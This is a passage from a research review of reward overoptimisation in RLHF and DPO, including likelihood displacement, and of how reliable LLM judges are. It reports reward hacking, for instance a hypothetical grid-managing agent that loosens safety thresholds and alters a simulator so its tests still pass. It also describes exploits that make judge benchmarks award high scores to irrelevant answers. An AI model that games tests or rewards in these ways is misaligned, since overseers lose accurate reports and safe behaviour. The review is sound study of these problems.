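The penalty does make training less sensitive to tiny changes in the reward. Xu proves this for entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, though the policy gives up some reward. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is also less sensitive. With a penalty weight of 0.1, changing scores by at most 0.001 makes no response more than about 2% more or less likely.

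A separate weakness is that the starting policy may not be a safe reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Suppose those people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because its data doesn't rule the action out. A trained policy that also takes the action 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

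They prove that this matters most in situations unlike any in the training data. There, an ideal statistical imitator must give some probability to any behaviour that a short program could describe, which may include getting the maximum reward. A policy can then get almost the highest possible reward with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data makes very little difference, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

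The theorem is about an idealised imitator, but Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The fine-tuned model exploited this kind of leftover probability, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They don't recommend replacing KL with another measure of distance, since the alternatives they considered were worse.

### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

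Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons in the preference data, M, and the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In one theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and only some responses are relevant to a given prompt. Under these assumptions, the gain is limited by the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the amount of relevant data.

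The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: for any function f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the reward's distance from its mean μ, where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

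t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This bound is linear in d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards. The expected maximum of n such rewards is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which leads to the second limit.

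If σ is 1, p is 1% and M is 300,000, the data limits the gain to 4.2, and a KL budget above 8.7 can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. The researchers also prove that a suitable dataset and reward model can come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

In practice, the KL budget K should grow with log(pM), so each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons M allows K to rise by about 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M. The rule doesn't give an exact budget, because p is hard to measure and the theory leaves a constant factor unspecified.

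Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

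This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxies, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Paired tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxy sizes when the labels had no noise. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

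The study didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. Instead, it reweighted sampled responses by their proxy scores, which leaves out anything a policy might discover during training. The fits show how the height of the peak depends on M, but they don't test whether the best KL budget follows the rule.

The theory predicts a plateau and doesn't explain the decline. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the reward model scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so unfamiliar responses get an average score. With this reward model, a larger KL budget never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models can give unfamiliar responses very high scores, which is why too large a budget can lower the true reward. Real reward models also generalise to responses that aren't in their data. The theory mostly ignores this, so its limit may understate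 what a given dataset can support.

### Could stronger optimisation end in catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable system pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes would tend to cause a catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent acting at random would be unlikely to manage either step.

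They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. The threshold lies between what a system would achieve by acting without any information and the much worse result of a capable system maximising an arbitrary reward. To stay above it, the fixed reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

bits ≥ D / p_att

D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one where the chance of "yes" is the safety threshold and one where it is roughly the result of maximising an arbitrary reward. The attainability, p_att, is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary result is 0.001 and p_att is one in a billion, then D is about 4 and the reward needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies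 at most one bit, so supplying that many would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about the true reward, there is some proxy that, when optimised by a limited amount, does better than acting without information. This resembles the rise and fall in the experiments, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out where to stop.

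The main objection is that the bound treats the reward of every outcome as independent, so learning that one way of loosening a safety threshold is bad would not help a reward model judge a slightly different way. A reward model that had learned a general rule against disabling safety systems could cover a vast number of outcomes with far less data.

The researchers address this with a second theorem, in which the outcomes in each group have the same reward. They argue that the number of bits could still be enormous, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a capable system can usually find at least one attainable outcome in a broad, safe group, the required number of bits is much smaller.

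The theorem also assumes that the system fully maximises a reward that never changes. Current language models usually have fixed parameters after release, and they don't explicitly maximise their training reward in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might still behave as if they did.

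## Does training directly on preference data avoid the problem?

Training directly on preference data does not avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but policies trained with it still get worse after an initial improvement as they move further from their starting point. DPO can also make the preferred answers in its own data less likely. In one experiment, this made two models much less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

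DPO removes the separate reward model, but it makes the policy its own reward model, so anything the policy learns wrongly from the preference data directly affects its behaviour. It was reasonable to hope that removing the reward model would solve the problem, because in RLHF the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### The implicit reward and the probability of an answer

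DPO widens the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses, without directly raising the probability of the better one. A response's implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], depends on how much more probable training has made it. The answers users get depend on the probability π(y|x) itself, which can rank the same pair differently. Suppose the starting policy gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a good one 0.01% of the time. If training halves the first figure and doubles the second, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and the loss falls, but the model still gives the bad answer 25 times as often as the good one.

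*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO as a way of predicting which of two responses people prefer, where the predicted response is the one with the higher implicit reward. A policy can predict preferences well by this measure and still usually give the worse response.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly.

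Even perfect training wouldn't always reach 100%. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and a share p of raters prefer response a to response b, the ideal policy under either RLHF or DPO satisfies

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose the starting policy favours the worse answer, b, by 100 to 1, and 70% of raters prefer a. Then p / (1 − p) is 2.33. If β is 0.1, the last factor is 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800, and the ideal policy favours a by 48 to 1. If β is 1, the factor is only 2.33, and the ideal policy still favours b by 43 to 1. Any β below about 0.18 would reverse the ranking. If only 51% of raters preferred a, β would have to be below 0.009 to reverse it.

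Real models fall well short of this ideal. On one dataset, four models trained with RLHF or DPO had ranking accuracies of 40% to 54%, 19 to 59 points below what the formula predicts for a typical β.

Part of the reason is that the loss may have to fall a long way before a ranking reverses. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the starting policy gives to the wrong and right responses. The loss starts at 0.69. In the 100-to-1 example, it must fall to 0.49 if β is 0.1, and to 0.01 if β is 1. Rankings of long responses can be harder to reverse because c can be much larger. If c is 50 and β is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.007. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had reversed by the time the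 loss on held-out data was lowest. Training had mostly widened the gaps in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model is bad, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, and a policy may answer well with a response that isn't in the pair. Their result on win rates is more worrying, because ranking accuracy and the win rate according to GPT-4 rose together early in DPO training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving as the win rate fell, so a developer who watched only that loss wouldn't have known that the responses were getting worse.

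### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found in RLHF. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they used seven values of β to set different KL budgets. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

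For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose KL budgets, the largest models usually peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO penalises any departure from a target gap between the two implicit rewards, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

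Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

Length explains only part of the decline. DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for long answers, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. The correction changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but the decline remained and may have become steeper. Length accounted for more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and under tight KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data.

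The study also tested whether the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs could warn of the problem. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no correlation with the policy's win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and arose only because larger models did better on both measures.

Their explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. If answers *a* and *b* start out equally likely, a policy that gives *a* 90% of the time and *b* 0.9% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that gives *a* 1% of the time and *b* 0.01% of the time, since both favour *a* by 100 to 1. About 99% of the time, the second policy gives answers that nobody compared. In RLHF, the policy would generate some of those answers during training, the reward model would score them, and the KL penalty would apply to them. Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so nothing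 in its loss directly discourages those answers.

The researchers reproduced this in a toy problem with a few dozen possible sequences and a single preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, though the amounts varied a lot between runs.

The main experiment used fairly small models and an LLM judge. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and DPO policies often write longer ones as training continues, so the judge's bias may have hidden some of the decline. The experiment had no RLHF runs for comparison, so it can't show which approach is more vulnerable. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes direct methods as more susceptible than RLHF.

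### When preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a rewording, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

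The first and simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When the two answers had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the probability of the preferred answer still fell, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word.

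The cause lies in how a language model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. As an illustration, let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for emphasis:

- "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 0).
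- The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −2), so the negation they share cancels out.
- Moving the hidden state in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −6 and of "Yes" by 0.

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favors "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

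For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. If H(a) and H(b) are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H(a) · H(b) − ‖H(a)‖²

To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, though it rose with the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

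The researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

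Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The full set of pairs came from the models being trained, so using a policy's own responses isn't enough to prevent displacement.

This is strong evidence that DPO can reverse the intended effect, but the conditions made that result unusually likely, because most pairs contained two answers of the same kind. Razin and colleagues note that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates initially improved as the probability of preferred responses fell, then declined as it fell further. They argue that some fall is inevitable because developers usually fine-tune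 the model on the preferred responses before DPO, so almost any change from that starting point makes those responses less likely.

Displacement is more likely to do harm on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning. Researchers are still looking for a loss that avoids displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero, and proposes alternatives that resist this.

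### How implicit and explicit reward models generalise

A DPO-trained policy can also score responses, using its implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response, while the implicit model uses the probabilities of the individual tokens.

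In a controlled test, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, meaning they almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement.

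Tokens that could fill the same position compete for probability. If training makes "Certainly" more likely at the start of an answer, it can make "Sure" less likely, and an implicit reward model then gives "Sure" a lower score. An explicit model can give both words high scores if their hidden states are similar. The researchers prove that in an extreme case, with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens never rises above 50%.

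They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on real preference data:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
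| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when similar content appeared in different words, as happens when a model is given new prompts of a familiar type. But they were about 10 points better when they moved from chat to maths and code. The paper doesn't establish why.

One earlier explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that involves finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models, but didn't generate a single correct route.

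The result also shows that a policy trained with DPO can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never produce a correct answer. To separate the scores by at least δ, the policy never needs to multiply the probability of correct answers by more than e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the starting policy solved the puzzle once in a trillion attempts, an increase of that size would have it solve the puzzle about once in 45 million.

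It is harder to say how much this harms the policy. Razin and colleagues suggest the implicit reward's poor generalisation may partly explain why DPO often does worse than RLHF, but Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy had little connection with a policy's win rate.

### Direct comparisons with PPO

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, and it can do nearly as well. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with both methods on five preference datasets. For each dataset, PPO's reward model learned from exactly the same pairs as DPO. The researchers then averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8 overall and 91.8 for safety:

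| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | DPO safety | PPO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO's average was higher than DPO's on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 at reasoning, while DPO was 2.5 points better at truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data; on the other four datasets the two methods were within a point of each other.

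The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on Chatbot Arena votes, which didn't reward safety, made the model less safe with both methods.

### Refreshing the pairs during training

Much of DPO's disadvantage comes from using a fixed set of responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the policy generated new responses for its training pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths problems and on real users' requests. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses to users. The last column shows win rates on a set of general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge and an adjustment for length:

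| Training method | New responses | Maths accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Once, before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

DPO with fresh pairs matched GRPO on maths and beat it on this measure of general requests, but GRPO did better on another set of requests scored by a newer judge. Generating new responses every 10 updates worked almost as well as generating them after every update, and it allows the responses to be produced in parallel.

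But new pairs need labels, and people can't supply them that quickly. On general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best and worst responses, then used its scores to pick the best version of each policy. Online DPO therefore brings back the separate assessor that DPO was supposed to remove, and the policy could exploit it. The win rates also came from LLM judges, so biases that the judges share with the reward model could account for part of the gain.

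### What a larger comparison found in 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same code and school-level maths problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 58.0% of the test problems, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the starting policy from the loss and averages over response length, solved 38.7%. With 7 billion parameters, the order of the last three methods reversed. SimPO reached 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and fine-tuning 76.4%, which was barely above the untrained model. Li didn't run reinforcement learning at that size, so the study can't show whether DPO matches it in larger models.

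Formatting explains much of the reversal. The main score counted an answer only if it followed a strict format. Li also reports results for a more lenient way of reading answers, which imply that the 9.4-point gap between SimPO and fine-tuning shrinks to less than one point.

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than the original DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO scored about 4 points higher than DPO but didn't meet the corrected threshold for significance. With only five runs each, the test could have missed real improvements.

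The differences between the five methods almost disappeared outside the training task. The best and worst methods were 0.54 points apart on harder maths problems and 0.47 points apart on general reasoning tests. Every problem had an answer that a program could check, so the study doesn't show which method is most likely to produce a model that learns to please a rater instead of being right.

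## Do the verdicts of automated judges track honesty, safety and correctness?

The best judges of 2026 identify correct answers far more reliably than those of 2024, at least on problems with a known solution. There is less evidence on honesty and safety, and it is less encouraging. Judges often miss edits that make a claim stronger than its evidence supports, and 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels in a safety dataset only slightly more often than chance.

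Many of the experiments described so far rely on win rates from LLM judges, so a systematic error in those judges would affect the experiments' conclusions.

### How a judge benchmark produces a score

Arena-Hard, a widely used judge benchmark, estimates how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe the procedure:

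1. The model under test and the baseline answer the same 500 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer and compares the other two with it. Its instructions tell it to correct mistakes and to consider helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and missing information.
3. The judge picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle.
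4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because many judges favour one position.
5. A statistical model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that version 2.0 counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. If the judge slightly prefers the model in one order and strongly prefers the baseline in the other, the model gets one win out of four for that prompt.

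The instructions don't mention safety, and the hard set in version 2.0 has 253 coding prompts and 247 maths prompts, so a model could get a high score without being given a dangerous request. AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, has 805 instructions, and more of them are open-ended. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

### High scores and independent tests

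If Arena-Hard measured correctness and safety, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared these scores for eight top-performing models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two large collections of tests with reference answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other.

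These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.42 to 0.86 for the 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.96 for the 0.81. Human votes also had only moderate correlations with LiveBench and HELM, at 0.65 and 0.68. A judge that imitated voters perfectly would have the same moderate correlations, so much of the gap comes from the difference between what voters prefer and what the tests measure.

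Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions. They used it to test three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, the largest gain of the three, while its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8 and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. For the other two models, Arena-Hard rose by 4.6 and 8.1 points, knowledge fell by 1.8 and 1.0 points, and the other scores changed little.

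These comparisons are more informative than the correlations because they follow the same model through one stage of training. But the models were small, and all three learned from the same preference dataset. A 20-point change in win rate also isn't directly comparable with a 2-point change in test accuracy.

The researchers treated a model as more honest if it did better on the knowledge tests, which include maths, coding and reasoning problems. They grant that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. However, the results concern correctness more than honesty, because the tests give a model no credit for honestly admitting it doesn't know an answer, and give full marks to a model that knows the answer but would deceive a user elsewhere.

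### Which changes to an answer lower its score

Feuer and colleagues had automated judges rate five criteria before giving an overall score, to find out what influences that score. The correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

This doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. The judge gave all the ratings in one reply, so if it favoured an answer overall, it could have rated the style highly for that reason. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score. Safety ratings were nearly identical for most of the models, so there was little variation in safety for the overall score to track.

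The researchers got clearer evidence by changing the answers themselves. They took the responses of their highest-scoring model, altered all of them in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results:

| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

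A model's score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an important factual error, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic.

The comparison between errors and sarcasm is not entirely fair. The researchers changed one fact by hand but had a model rewrite the whole answer in a sarcastic tone. The judge's instructions also asked for a friendly tone, so the sarcastic answer violated them in every sentence. And GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak model that may have missed many of the errors, so we can't tell from the 13% how heavily it weighs the errors it detects.

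The result for compressed answers is harder to explain away. Their score fell by almost two thirds, even though the judge was told to value conciseness and not to favour longer responses, and the model that shortened the answers was told to keep every factual claim. Some compressed answers may have been hard to follow, but the judge apparently gave much more weight to a full, conventional presentation than it was instructed to.

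People can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately. Researchers have shown that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question could top a benchmark scored by an automated judge, if the answer's wording took advantage of the format in which the judge received it. Ordinary models don't produce such answers by accident, but a high win rate alone can't establish that a model answered the questions.

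### Agreement with people and with correct answers

The usual defence of automated judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports that on MT-Bench, an older set of questions with human comparisons of the answers, people agreed with each other 65% of the time. On average, 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, or 70% after the researchers combined the verdicts from both orders of the answers.

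In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items have labels for objective correctness instead of preference. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Released | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84% | 66% |
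| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |

These judges agree with people at similar rates, but they differ much more in how well they recognise correct answers. A developer who chose Llama 3.3 70B because it agrees with people would get a judge that is wrong on a third of JudgeBench items, compared with about half for random guessing.

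The table also shows that the 2024 results no longer describe the best judges. Norman and colleagues switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning to keep the conditions equal, so they might do even better in normal use. But JudgeBench is public, and some of its questions may have been in the newer models' training data. Doing well on it may also depend on the judge being able to solve the problem itself, which won't always be possible when it assesses a stronger model.

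The MT-Bench percentages in the table leave out comparisons that people called a tie. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.38 to 0.51 across the 21 judges. The ties probably explain most of the gap between the two measures, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, so chance can't account for most of the gap. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of comparisons.

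A judge can also agree with people without assessing whether the answers are true. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that uses only the surface form of two answers, and it matched 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is deliberately made to look better. The judges chose the better answer only 46% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of presenting the answers. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge scored 89%.

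The judges' internal activations contained more information than their verdicts. A small classifier trained on those activations identified the better answer 85% of the time. Removing the influence of length and other surface features lowered this to 69%. Many wrong verdicts therefore came from judges that had encoded relevant information but didn't use it well. The sample includes some very small models, so the 46% doesn't apply to judges like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

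### Correcting for length

Length control can greatly change individual models' scores. On AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a raw win rate of 66% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 32%, although human voters placed the two models close together. With length control, their win rates were 49% and 47%. But across 23 models, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.75 with length control and 0.76 without it, so length control didn't improve the ranking overall.

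Norman and colleagues report that length hardly affects current judges, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for all 21. This is hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that length alone predicts 62% of the human labels in MT-Bench. A judge that usually agrees with those labels should also show a clear correlation with length, even if length doesn't influence its verdicts. The near-zero correlations may therefore come from how the researchers calculated them, so they aren't strong evidence that the bias has gone.

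### Does skill at judging reveal a well-aligned model?

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) proposes that models better at recognising good answers are also better at writing them. If so, a developer could rank models by how well they judge, without anyone assessing the models' own answers.

They tested this with 15 models, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. GPT-4o ranked the models as writers by comparing each model's answers with a baseline's. Each model then judged the same kind of pairs, and the researchers ranked the models as judges by how closely their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts.

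These figures exclude pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Those pairs made up 51% of the Arena-Hard pairs and 58% of the AlpacaEval pairs. With them included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74.

The researchers turned 2,671 of the remaining comparisons into a benchmark called AlignEval and tested 23 models on it. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.86 with Chatbot Arena's when GPT-4o supplied the verdicts treated as correct, and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.91, but AlignEval is cheaper because developers can reuse the same verdicts for every new model.

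High correlations don't establish that the oracle's verdicts are right. Suppose GPT-4o overrates confident answers. A model with the same tendency will write confident answers and also score them highly as a judge, so it will rank highly as both a writer and a judge. The comparison with Chatbot Arena avoids this circularity by using public votes, but those can have the same bias.

General ability probably also explains much of the correlation. The 23 models range from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 405B, and larger models tend to be better at both writing and judging. Among the ten models that people ranked highest, the correlation for the Claude version of AlignEval falls to about 0.47. IFEval is a program that checks whether answers follow instructions about things like format, not whether they are true. Yet across all 23 models, its correlation with the human ranking is 0.92, higher than that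 of either version of AlignEval.

Liu and colleagues also define alignment as following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality answers. They acknowledge that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training the model to judge, without making it better aligned.

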